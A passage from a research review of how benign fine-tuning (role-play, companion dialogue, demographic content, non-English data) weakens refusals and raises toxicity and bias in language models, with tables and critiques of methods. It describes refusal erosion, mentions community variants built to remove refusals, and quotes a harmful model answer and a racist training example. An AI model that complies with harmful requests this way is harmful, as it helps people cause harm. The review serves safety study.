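where *R* is the role score, *U* is the unsafe score, and *p* is the probability of the answer under the character prompt (char), the unsafe prompt (bad) or no system prompt (0). They flag an example if its unsafe score is higher than its role score. The term for no system prompt cancels in this comparison, so an example is flagged exactly when the unsafe instructions make its answer more probable than the character description alone does.

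The model still trains on the flagged examples, but with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions on them:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss over all the data. The second, calculated on the flagged examples, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

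With full fine-tuning of Llama, SaRFT raised the average refusal rate from 73.0% to 87.1% without lowering the role-play score. With LoRA, it raised the rate from 83.3% to 93.6% but lowered the role-play score by 1.2 points. SaRFT also improved refusals on Qwen and Gemma with both training methods.

This shows that role-play training need not reduce safety so much, but it supports the explanation less strongly. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same penalty to randomly chosen examples, Llama refused 82.9% of requests. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from keeping the model close to its original behaviour on some of the data, regardless of which examples were chosen. Choosing them by the role and unsafe scores added 4.2 points. If single runs vary as much as in Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, a difference averaged over ten characters would have to exceed about 3.5 points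 to be distinguishable from noise, so the added benefit is probably real but only slightly above that threshold.

The share of flagged examples is also a rough predictor of risk. It was 40.4% for Krueger and 41.3% for Gaston, compared with 27.2% for Queen Catherine and 19.7% for Hawking. This separates the villains from the other two but predicts the wrong order within each pair. Gaston had slightly more flagged data than Krueger but refused almost twice as often, and Queen Catherine had more than Hawking but also refused more often.

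Zhao and colleagues read through Gaston's examples and found that the flagged answers were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest. A model trained on abrasive answers could plausibly become ruder to its users, but testing this would require measuring toxicity on harmless questions as well as harmful ones.

### A role in the prompt, with the same answers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, varied the role given in the instructions, without writing the answers in a character's voice. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who trained models on 4chan posts.) In MedicalInstruct, one of their datasets, every example opens with an instruction to answer truthfully as "a medical professional", and they trained models with and without that instruction. They also took CRAFTSG, a set of questions and answers about Singapore written by GPT-4, and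 added an instruction to answer as a tourist guide.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on versions with reformatted answers. A language model rewrote the MedicalInstruct answers as structured lists and removed the lists from the CRAFTSG answers. In another version of CRAFTSG, they also deleted statements such as "as an AI", which appeared in about 15% of answers. Within each comparison, the answers were identical with and without the role.

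Each model then answered 5,000 harmful questions asked plainly and 5,000 strengthened with jailbreak techniques. The table shows how many percentage points the role added to the share of unsafe answers:

| Training data | Llama-3, plain | Llama-3, jailbreak | Mistral, plain | Mistral, jailbreak | Qwen2, plain | Qwen2, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | +1.4 | +18.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 | −2.3 | +1.7 |
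| Medical, reformatted | +1.5 | +24.6 | −2.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Singapore | +1.3 | +6.8 | +3.9 | −2.0 | +0.6 | −1.9 |
| Singapore, reformatted | +1.4 | +3.8 | +2.0 | −3.7 | −0.1 | −6.4 |
| Singapore, reformatted, no AI statements | +24.9 | +6.0 | −5.2 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +6.5 |

The role made Llama-3 less safe in all ten comparisons. Mistral and Qwen2 became safer in some comparisons and less safe in others, and the changes averaged close to zero. Li and colleagues conclude that role-play usually harms safety, but their results support that only for Llama-3. The paper reports only one result per condition, so many of the smaller changes could be noise.

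The prompts with and without the role label also differed in format. With the label, the role was in the instruction field and the question was in a separate "input" field. Without it, the question moved to the instruction field, and the prompt template changed to match. This difference in format may explain some of the effect on Llama-3.

Training loss can't explain the effect, however. For Llama-3, the loss was the same to two decimal places with and without the role, while reformatting the medical answers cut the loss by more than half. Li and colleagues suggest that a role disturbs the model's idea of itself as a helpful and respectful assistant, but they call the process "still mysterious".

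### The speaker's identity in the answers

The text of the answers mattered much more in one comparison. Deleting the AI statements from the reformatted Singapore answers raised Llama-3's share of unsafe answers to plain questions from 3.1% to 39.3%, without any role in the prompt. Mistral's share rose from 24.0% to 38.0%, and Qwen2's from 4.3% to 5.8%. Adding the tourist guide to the version without AI statements raised Llama-3's share to 64.2%.

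Answers in which the speaker says it is an AI may keep the assistant character in place, and a role may do the most damage when nothing in the answers does this. But GPT-4 usually followed these statements with an apology or a remark that it couldn't provide current information, so deleting the statements also removed thousands of small refusals. Practice at refusing may have protected the model.

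A model can also turn toxic while still describing itself as an assistant. Fraser and colleagues recorded a sexual taunt from GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on Dolly, in which the model called itself "a digital assistant" while insulting the user. A check that a fine-tuned model still describes itself as an AI would have missed this.

The two experiments suggest that a character's voice in the answers is more dangerous than a professional title in the prompt. A model trained on Krueger's data refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests, while the medical title changed the share of unsafe answers to plain questions by at most 2.3 points in any model. The comparison is loose, since the tests and judges differ and a serial killer is a more extreme role than a doctor. A cleaner experiment would use the same questions in four conditions. The prompt would either include the villain's name or omit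 it, and the answers would be in either the villain's voice or a neutral one. Scoring the output for toxicity and stereotypes would show whether the voice brings back abusive language or only makes the model more compliant.

### Companion and empathetic data

Companion apps use a milder kind of character, one that is warm and supportive. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models on 1,431 examples from each of four collections of supportive or personality-based dialogue. The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model did not refuse:

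| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 59.7 | 36.7 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.0 | 88.3 | 59.0 |
| ESConv (emotional support) | 55.3 | 44.3 | 41.0 |
| Empathetic dialogues selected by an earlier method | 78.0 | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| PersonaFuse, with disagreeable users | 36.0 | 43.3 | 34.3 |

(A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, already answered 94% of the requests before training, so it had little safety to lose.)

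All four datasets consist of conversations and contain the same number of examples, yet SmolLM3's results after training span 45 points, so conversational form alone can't predict the damage. The PersonaFuse dialogues, whose users are sceptical and blunt, improved safety in all three models, by 16 points in Mistral and by 2 to 4 points in the other two. Cheung and Yang argue that ordinary supportive dialogue teaches a model to be both warm and compliant, while dialogue with difficult users gives it examples of being warm without giving in.

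The scores probably exaggerate some of the differences. A keyword detector counted an answer as harmful unless it contained one of about 30 refusal phrases such as "I cannot". A model trained on casual chat might reply "Why would you want to hurt him?", which the detector would count as harmful even though it offers no help.

The second experiment used the same source conversations, but GPT-4o rewrote the assistant's replies to be warmer. Training on these replies raised the rate of unrefused requests in two of four models. In another version, GPT-4o made the users less agreeable and left the assistant's replies unchanged, which recovered much of the lost safety. A third version combined disagreeable users with warm, calming replies and improved on all four original models. The experiment had no group trained on the unedited conversations, so the effect of warmth can't be fully separated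 from the effect of training on this dataset at all.

The evidence for this explanation from the models' activations is weak. If training on warm dialogue ties warmth to compliance, the activation directions for the two should move closer together. Cheung and Yang found that the directions moved further apart in all four models, and that the version with disagreeable users separated them only slightly more in three of the four.

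Toxicity may respond differently to the same kind of data. Cheung and Yang cite a 2022 study by Lahnala and colleagues in which empathetic dialogue reduced toxic output, most of all when the dialogue showed an effort to understand the other person's perspective. The third dataset in the table follows that study's method without its toxicity screening step, and almost doubled the share of requests that Qwen didn't refuse. The 2022 study predates most aligned chat models, so it can't show that such data prevent a rebound, but it is a reason not to infer toxicity from these compliance scores.

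### Toxicity after ordinary small talk

In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) measured toxicity after conversational fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with a memory-saving form of LoRA on PersonaChat, in which paid workers make small talk under assigned personas. This non-toxic data served as a baseline for experiments in which an attacker adds abusive dialogue. A classifier scored the model's replies to 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic conversations, and the researchers averaged the results over three training runs.

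After clean training, 8.8% of replies to toxic conversations were offensive, and almost none of the replies to non-toxic ones were. On a second set of conversations, 13.1% of replies agreed with a toxic remark, expressed a biased opinion or ignored signs of distress. The study combines these three faults into one rate, with no separate figure for bias. The classifiers missed about 40% of toxic examples in testing, so the true rates may be higher.

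Cheruvu and colleagues attribute the remaining toxicity to the model they started from. They may be right, but the clean baseline is itself a fine-tuned model, and measuring rebound requires a comparison with Llama-2-7B-Chat before it was fine-tuned on PersonaChat. BART, a much smaller model with no safety alignment, produced offensive replies only 2.5% of the time after the same kind of training. A low rate of offensive replies after fine-tuning on small talk therefore doesn't require alignment, and may only reflect bland replies.

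Surface toxicity scores may miss some of the harm in dialogue. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites evidence that conversations written by language models can contain threats and covert harms in seemingly neutral language.

### Conversational form as a separate driver

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the dialogue format itself affects toxicity or bias. Researchers would have to fine-tune a model on the same content twice, once as a single instruction and answer and once as a dialogue, and compare the results. Taraghi and colleagues found little difference between conversational and coding data, but those datasets also differ in subject. SAMSum pairs chat dialogues with summaries, so the conversation appears only in the prompt and the model learns to write summaries.

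*TurnWise* (2026) comes closest, because it compares how models perform in single-turn and multi-turn chat and adds synthetic multi-turn training data. Fine-tuning on these data narrowed the performance gap by up to 12.8 points but lowered scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following. These results measure ability, which a model can lose without becoming more toxic.

The evidence that conversational form brings back toxicity or bias therefore comes from datasets that also differ in other ways. Small talk is usually short, and Xing and colleagues found that short tweets raised harmful compliance much more than long ones. People also wrote many of the popular dialogue collections, and several experiments suggest that fine-tuning on unfamiliar answers harms a model more than fine-tuning on its own. Either property could make conversational data look harmful even if the form had no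 effect. A useful test would keep the wording and total length of the answers the same and vary only how they are divided into turns. Until someone runs that test, the claim about conversational form is conjecture.

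## Data about demographic groups

No published experiment seems to have varied only the amount of text about demographic groups in a fine-tuning set, so nobody knows whether such text changes bias more than other text. Related experiments show that training on opinions or ratings from different groups produces different models, and that training a model against gender bias changes its answers about other attributes. But measured bias can also rise without any demographic data, because the model has become more likely to guess.

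### The hypothesis

Suppose a developer has two versions of a dataset with the same number of examples, the same length and the same style. One version mentions gender, race, religion or age, and the other doesn't. Let *B* be the bias score, *M* the aligned model, and *M*<sub>dem</sub> and *M*<sub>neu</sub> the models trained on the demographic and neutral versions. The hypothesis is

$$|B(M_{\text{dem}}) - B(M)| > |B(M_{\text{neu}}) - B(M)|$$

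It concerns the size of the change, because demographic data could lower bias as well as raise it. Only a rise counts as rebound.

At least four kinds of data fit the description, and they could have quite different effects:

- Neutral mentions, such as a question about swimming lessons for a grandmother of 80.
- Skewed associations, as when every nurse in the data is a woman. Each sentence is harmless, but together they form a stereotype.
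- Opinions from a particular group, such as survey answers given by Republicans. The text need not name the group at all.
- Data meant to reduce bias, such as questions that invite a stereotype, paired with answers that avoid it.

*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that people rarely state their own identity when they write, so explicit mentions of a group may instead express what outsiders believe about it. This may be true even of mentions that look neutral.

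### Skewed associations

Counting mentions in the training data was a poor guide to bias in OLMo 3, whose developer published that data. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter version from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. At each stage, the model wrote short stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts didn't specify the worker's gender, and a classifier inferred it from the story.

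The supervised fine-tuning data linked most of these occupations mainly with men. Absorbing those links should have made the model write about more men, but it wrote about more women. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. For an occupation that the base model split evenly, this would mean 70%, 73% and 76% women. The fine-tuning data contained 7.7% more female words than male ones overall, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain the shift. The share of women rose across occupations, so the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

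Some of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction. That can't explain the further rise from 2.31 to 3.14, because the prompts stayed the same. The experiment traces how alignment changed a base model, so it is not a case of rebound. It also did not include a second model trained on rebalanced data.

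A word count would also miss other kinds of bias. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, stories about men were more varied in content than the base model's after every training stage, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women were only 0.27 standard deviations more varied than the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, and were not significantly more varied after the later stages.

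### Opinions and ratings from particular groups

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. The study used answers from the Pew American Trends Panel, a US opinion survey, to adapt four aligned models to each of 13 groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. Groups within the same category had the same questions and the same number of examples (28,170 each for Democrats and Republicans), but differed in which answers the training marked as preferred.

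DPO raised the models' agreement with the target group's most common answer from 29.1% to 40.6% on questions where the groups disagreed, while agreement with the other groups' answers fell slightly, to 28.0%. The models' sycophancy, or tendency to agree with users when it isn't warranted, also changed in ways that varied by group. These changes in sycophancy appeared on test questions that didn't hint at anyone's demographic group, so opinion data can affect behaviour well outside the subject of the survey.

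But answering like a particular group is different from stereotyping people. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure social bias or toxicity, and they had no neutral dataset for comparison because every fine-tuned model learned some group's opinions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) also aims to predict public opinion, and *AlignSurvey* (2025) scores its group-level predictions by how closely they fit real survey answers. OpinionGPT, described in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), uses a separate LoRA module for each demographic group, trained on a Reddit forum associated with that group. Its creators wanted to make biases visible. Its training data are both social-media text and a group's views, so if toxicity rose, it would be unclear which property was responsible.

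Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured toxicity. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. They then used DPO to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using the same number of ratings for both groups in each pair. They repeated the experiments on seven models.

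Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's, probably because men had rated the same kinds of answers as less toxic, so their ratings discouraged abuse less. This is direct evidence that the source of the ratings affects toxicity, but not that demographic subject matter does, because all the raters saw material about gender. The gap between two trained models also can't show whether either became more toxic than the original. For the political and ethnic comparisons, the main outcome was emotional awareness, where the gaps were 5.0 and 4.7 points, respectively.

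Ali and colleagues also found that keeping every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking a majority vote.

### Training a model against gender bias

Data designed to reduce one bias can change a model's answers about other groups, which is called bias spillover. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, tested this on the aligned models Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They turned each of 3,847 gender questions from BBQ into two training pairs, and each pair contrasted the correct answer with one of the wrong ones. Half the questions were ambiguous and half disambiguated.

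They trained each model with DPO and a memory-saving form of LoRA for one epoch, then tested it on 961 other gender questions and on all BBQ questions about other attributes. They treated questions about transgender people as a separate attribute. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Attribute | Mistral, ambiguous | Llama, ambiguous | Qwen, ambiguous | Mistral, disambiguated | Llama, disambiguated | Qwen, disambiguated |
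|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (target) | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 | +29.6 | +10.6 | +8.1 |
| Transgender identity | +4.4 | +3.9 | +0.7* | +23.4 | +19.0 | +3.2 |
| Age | +1.9 | +6.4 | +8.4 | +23.6 | +9.7 | +3.3 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 | +26.7 | +9.1 | +4.9 |
| Nationality | +4.2 | +3.3 | +3.1 | +20.0 | +4.4 | +2.4 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 | +25.1 | +20.3 | +8.8 |
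| Race | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 | +25.5 | +3.5 | +1.3 |
| Religion | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.8 | +23.5 | +17.2 | +7.3 |
| Socioeconomic status | +0.9 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +26.4 | +8.2 | +6.6 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −0.2* | +33.2 | +12.6 | +7.4 |

(*The paper prints +13.66 and −2.09 for these two, but its own overall accuracies for Qwen imply +0.7 and −0.2, which also fit the reported p-values much better.)

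Accuracy on the two kinds of question combined rose for every attribute in every model. Losses appeared only on ambiguous questions, where physical appearance was the only attribute on which all three models got significantly worse. Llama also got significantly worse on disability and sexual orientation.

The results vary more between attributes than the average suggests. Paraschou and colleagues report mean gains of 2.8 to 3.7 points on ambiguous questions, but these averages include gender itself, and even the questions used for training. Across the nine other attributes in the table, the mean gain was 1.1 points for Mistral, 0.3 for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen, so a fall of 14 points on one attribute is large by comparison.

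Part of Mistral's fall in accuracy comes from the scoring. Before training, it gave no valid answer to 31 of the 788 ambiguous questions about appearance, and the accuracy figure leaves those out. Counting them as wrong reduces the fall from 11.0 points to 7.6. Llama gave a valid answer to all 788 questions before and after training, and its number of correct answers fell from 454 to 341.

Whether these models became more prejudiced is less clear. Accuracy on ambiguous questions is the share of "unknown" answers, so Llama named a person in 57% of the appearance questions, up from 42%. The paper gives no bias score to show how often those answers followed the stereotype. Llama's bias score on ambiguous questions would have risen by about a third if its preference among the groups stayed the same, but would hardly have changed if that preference had weakened by a quarter.

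The training may have made the models more likely to name someone. Half of it rewarded doing so, and the disambiguated results for physical appearance improved by 9 to 25 points. A model that names someone more often when the text supports an answer might also do so more often when it doesn't. Training a control model on similar reading questions about cities or animals would show whether the gender content mattered. Paraschou and colleagues had no such control, and they acknowledge that training and testing on the same benchmark makes it hard to separate content from format. However, they cite work by Chand and colleagues, who used StereoSet and found that training against gender or racial bias had side effects on other attributes, so the problem may not be confined to BBQ.

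### The Faces dataset

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) uses a dataset of about 1,800 photographs of faces, each paired with a question that invites a racial stereotype and an answer that supplies one. In one example, the answer asserts that a Black teenager has already joined a gang. Language models wrote the questions and answers for the experiment. Because the dataset is not benign, it is not a good test of demographic content alone.

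Gulati and Raval trained Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images and text, on 1,500 of these pairs. They then asked it 250 general questions about unrelated pictures and gave it 150 text-only prompts. Another model scored its answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and only the worst of three answers to each question counted. The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on the picture questions and reached 41.2 on the text-only prompts.

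This resembles the malicious behaviour that other models showed after training on deliberately bad advice. Some answers to ordinary picture questions contained stereotypes, but the score covers harmful behaviour in general, so it doesn't measure how much racial bias increased.

Gulati and Raval also varied the share of harmful examples and concluded that 10% was enough to do substantial damage. That result needs checking, because they report the same score, 39.12 ± 1.51, for 10% harmful data and for a model trained entirely on harmful data with a LoRA rank of 8. In any case, they varied the share of racist answers, not the share of demographic content. A test of the hypothesis would keep the faces and questions but use respectful answers, like those the paper prints beside its racist examples.

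### Measured bias without demographic data

Training on any subject can raise a model's bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions if it makes the model answer "unknown" less often, as in the earlier worked example. Glaese and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised Sparrow's average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, while its accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 87% to 65%, which means it guessed almost three times as often.

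The ambiguous bias score has a simpler form that makes the effect easy to see. Multiplying out the formula gives

$$s_{\text{amb}} = \frac{n_{\text{biased}} - n_{\text{against}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

where *n*<sub>against</sub> is the number of answers that contradict the stereotype and *n*<sub>all</sub> counts every question, including those answered "unknown". Sparrow's average figures correspond roughly to the following counts for 1,000 ambiguous questions. The middle row is hypothetical and keeps the original preference, with about 69% of guesses following the stereotype.

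| | "Unknown" | Follows stereotype | Contradicts it | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 870 | 90 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Fewer "unknown" answers, same preference | 650 | 242 | 108 | 0.13 |
| After reinforcement learning | 650 | 225 | 125 | 0.10 |

More frequent guessing alone would have raised the score to 0.13, a larger rise than Glaese and colleagues observed. On these figures, the share of guesses that followed the stereotype fell to about 64%. The calculation is approximate because it uses rounded averages over 11 categories, which may have changed by different amounts.

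The increase still matters to users, who would see 225 stereotyped answers instead of 90. But a developer could restore much of the original behaviour by training the model to indicate when the text doesn't contain the answer, without changing any of its associations with groups.

Loss of abstention doesn't fully explain the rise in Sparrow's bias, because its bias score also rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender, which has no "unknown" option. Winogender tests whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype. Sparrow's training also included some demographic content, in conversations where people tried to make the model break its rule against stereotypes.

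General conversational data also made models abstain less often in the Prompt-Tuning runs described earlier, but their bias score fell. Guessing more often raises the bias score only if the guesses still lean towards the stereotype.

Sparrow's larger increases included those for physical appearance, disability and age. The three models trained on gender questions were also weakest on physical appearance, despite very different training data. BBQ's appearance questions may lead models to guess more than its other questions do, so a drop on them would be weak evidence that bias had spread from gender. This is conjecture, but looking at each model's guesses would help test it.

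Researchers can separate preference from abstention in at least two ways. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) removes the "unknown" option, so the model has to choose between the groups. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) keeps the option and separately reports the model's preference when it gives another answer. Its fine-tuned model correctly answered "unknown" to 97% of ambiguous questions, and 57% of its other answers went against the stereotype.

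### Varying only the demographic content

Bias can change even when the demographic content of the training data stays the same. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions from WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, using the model's own reasoning as the answers. One version of the data had clean questions, and the other had the same questions with language learners' errors added. The 8,978 answers were identical, but the model trained on questions with errors had a significantly higher bias score on BBQ than both the model trained on clean questions and the original model. A study of demographic content therefore has to keep the quality of the writing constant too.

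A direct test could start with ordinary instruction data and change only the descriptions of people. One version might use "my Muslim neighbour" and another "my new neighbour". A third could mention each group as often as the first but always give its members the same job, to separate the effect of skewed associations from that of neutral mentions. Varying the share of altered examples would show whether more demographic content has a larger effect.

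The researchers would also have to decide whether to put the mentions in the prompts or the answers. Instruction tuning often calculates the loss only on the answers, so the model never learns to produce a group label that appears only in the prompt. Mentions in the answers might have a larger effect, but they could also inflate toxicity scores, since classifiers tend to overestimate the toxicity of text about minorities.

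## Non-English data

One well-controlled study shows that fine-tuning a model on harmless text in another language can change how often it complies with harmful requests, but that the size and even the direction of the change depend on the model and the test language. The evidence on toxicity comes from a few community-made models whose training also differed in other ways, and none of the main experiments measured social bias.

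### The same examples in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) varied almost nothing but the language of the data. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 English instructions and answers modelled on Dolly, and checked by hand that none touched on safety. Gemini then translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

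They used LoRA to train six aligned models on each version: a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each combination of model and version with three seeds, in separate runs of one and three epochs. Including the six original models and 27 extra runs to check the training settings, there were 357 models.

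Each model answered the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, both in English and in its training language. Native speakers reviewed every translated request and rewrote the inaccurate ones. A translation model turned the non-English answers back into English, and a judge model decided whether each answer complied. These are the changes in compliance after one epoch:

| Model | Tested in English | Tested in the training language |
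|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Rose sharply for every language except Irish | Rose sharply for every language except Irish |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Rose for every language | Mixed |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Fell for every language except Chinese | Fell for every language except Chinese |
| Gemma-3-4B | Hardly moved for English, mostly fell for the others | Rose sharply, fourfold for Portuguese |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rose for every language | Rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish |

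(Qwen3-4B also generally complied less in English.)

Gemma-3-4B is the most worrying case in practice. A developer who adapted it to Portuguese and ran only the standard English test could easily conclude that it was as safe as before, even though it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese.

In two-thirds of cases, compliance rose by a larger factor for a model trained and tested in another language than for the same model trained and tested in English. Comparing factors makes the non-English results look worse, though, because compliance usually started lower in those languages. Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose from 16.6% to 42.0% in Hindi (a factor of 2.5, or 25 points) and from 30.2% to 65.5% in English (a factor of 2.2, or 35 points).

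Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues did not break down the results by topic, so they give no separate figure for hate speech or discrimination. In one example they print, about joining a neo-Nazi organisation, a model trained and tested in English replied that such groups are extremist and illegal in most countries, while one trained and tested in Portuguese praised the mentorship that members receive. The Portuguese model's answer is harmful, but its polite, promotional wording might not register as toxic.

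### Whether language is the cause

The nine datasets have the same content and the same number of examples, which rules out most alternative explanations that affect other studies. However, translation also affected the accuracy of the data. Native speakers checked a tenth of each dataset and found that 17% of the Irish examples were inaccurate, compared with 1% or 2% in the other languages. The exception for Irish in Gemma-3-1B may therefore be due to poor data.

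Hindi also had its own translation instructions. A reviewer had complained about leftover English words, so the researchers told Gemini to use everyday vocabulary and no Latin script. The Hindi data may therefore be more colloquial than the rest, and it produced the highest compliance when Gemma-3-1B answered in English. The number of training tokens probably also differed between languages, because many models split Hindi or Greek text into more tokens than the equivalent English.

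Tests in the training language are harder to interpret because fine-tuning can also change how well a model writes that language. A model that writes poor Portuguese can't give much help with a crime in Portuguese, so if training improves its Portuguese, compliance can rise without any loss of safety. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues raise this possibility. Qwen3-0.6B seems to have lost ability instead. It became less likely to comply with harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and the researchers suspect it was breaking down. After five epochs, harmful compliance often dropped to zero across the models, which they also attribute to collapse.

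The English tests are easier to interpret because every model received identical requests and nobody had to translate the answers. Models trained on different languages still differ greatly on these tests, so the language, or something introduced by translating the training data, probably has some effect.

If anything, widely used languages did more damage than languages with little text online, even though developers have probably done less safety training in the rarer languages. In the training-language tests, compliance rose more for widely used languages in two of the smaller models, with rank correlations of 0.84 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.70 for Gemma-3-1B. None of the six correlations in the English tests was significant. Chance could easily explain the weaker of the two significant correlations, since there were 12 in all. Poor measurement could also have lowered the scores for rare languages,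 as only 74% of the Irish and Tagalog answers kept their meaning when translated back into English.

### A check on the training settings

LoRA normally multiplies its added matrices by a scaling factor, α/*r*, where *r* is the rank and α is a number the researcher chooses. A larger factor makes the same matrices change the model more. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues used a factor of 8 in the main experiment, which they describe as a high-plasticity setting, and repeated part of it with a factor of 2. The table gives compliance rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds:

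| Model | Training language | English test, before | Factor 2 | Factor 8 | Training-language test, before | Factor 2 | Factor 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
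| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

They conclude that all the models also drifted significantly at the lower factor. That is true of most rows, but Llama-3.2-1B trained on English moved by only half a point.

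The check also shows that the ranking of languages can depend on the setting. With a factor of 2, Gemma-3-1B was 7 points less compliant in English after training on Portuguese than after training on English, but with a factor of 8 it was 6.5 points more compliant. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Hindi, its compliance with Hindi requests rose slightly at the lower factor and fell by 9 points at the higher one.

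The paper's table gives averages but not the spread between seeds. Fraser and colleagues' most extreme result came from Llama-3.2-1B on this same benchmark, and it implies that two averages of three runs should differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In the English test, Llama's gaps between English and the other two languages exceed that threshold at both factors, which is the best evidence in the table that non-English data weaken refusals more than English data do.

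Hindi training data were riskier than English data for the smaller Llama, but not for a larger one. When Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the lower factor, its compliance with English requests rose more after English training than after Hindi training. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters complied less after training in either language.

### Drift in the activations

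To look for an explanation inside the models, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues compared their activations on 44 harmful prompts, one for each SORRY-Bench topic, and 44 harmless ones. For each layer ℓ, they calculated a direction that separates the two groups:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h_\ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h_\ell(x)]$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*) is the activation at the last token of prompt *x*. Subtracting the original model's direction from the fine-tuned model's gives the drift caused by training. They took this drift at a layer 80% of the way through each model, reduced it to two dimensions with principal component analysis, and measured its length. They then compared this length with the change in compliance on English requests.

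In five of the six models, training on English data caused the largest drift, yet it often left compliance closest to its original level. In both Llama models, compliance rose most when drift was smallest. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, refusals increased when drift was small, and the two remaining models showed no consistent relationship between drift and compliance. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues suggest that a small shift leaves a model uncertain about a request, and that its architecture determines whether it tends to comply or refuse.

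The measurements are only weak evidence for this. The length of a shift doesn't show its direction, so a shift towards refusal looks the same as an equally large shift towards compliance. All 88 prompts were in English, so we would expect English training to move these activations most anyway. The three families also differ in their pre-training data and alignment, and either difference could explain the contrast as well as architecture does. Drift is also hard to use for prediction, because a small drift would have to count as a warning in Llama but as reassurance in Gemma-3-4B.

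### Toxicity in community models

For toxicity itself, the main evidence is the last part of the 2024 study in which Hawkins and colleagues also fine-tuned models on Dolly. They looked on Hugging Face for popular variants of the same six aligned models and found that many of them aimed to improve another language or to remove refusals. The German, Chinese, Italian and Japanese variants gave these toxicity rates:

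| Model | 1,000 severe prompts | 1,000 random prompts | All 2,400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, aligned | 7.2% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| German variant (SauerkrautLM) | 5.7% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Chinese variant (Chinese-Chat) | 10.2% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
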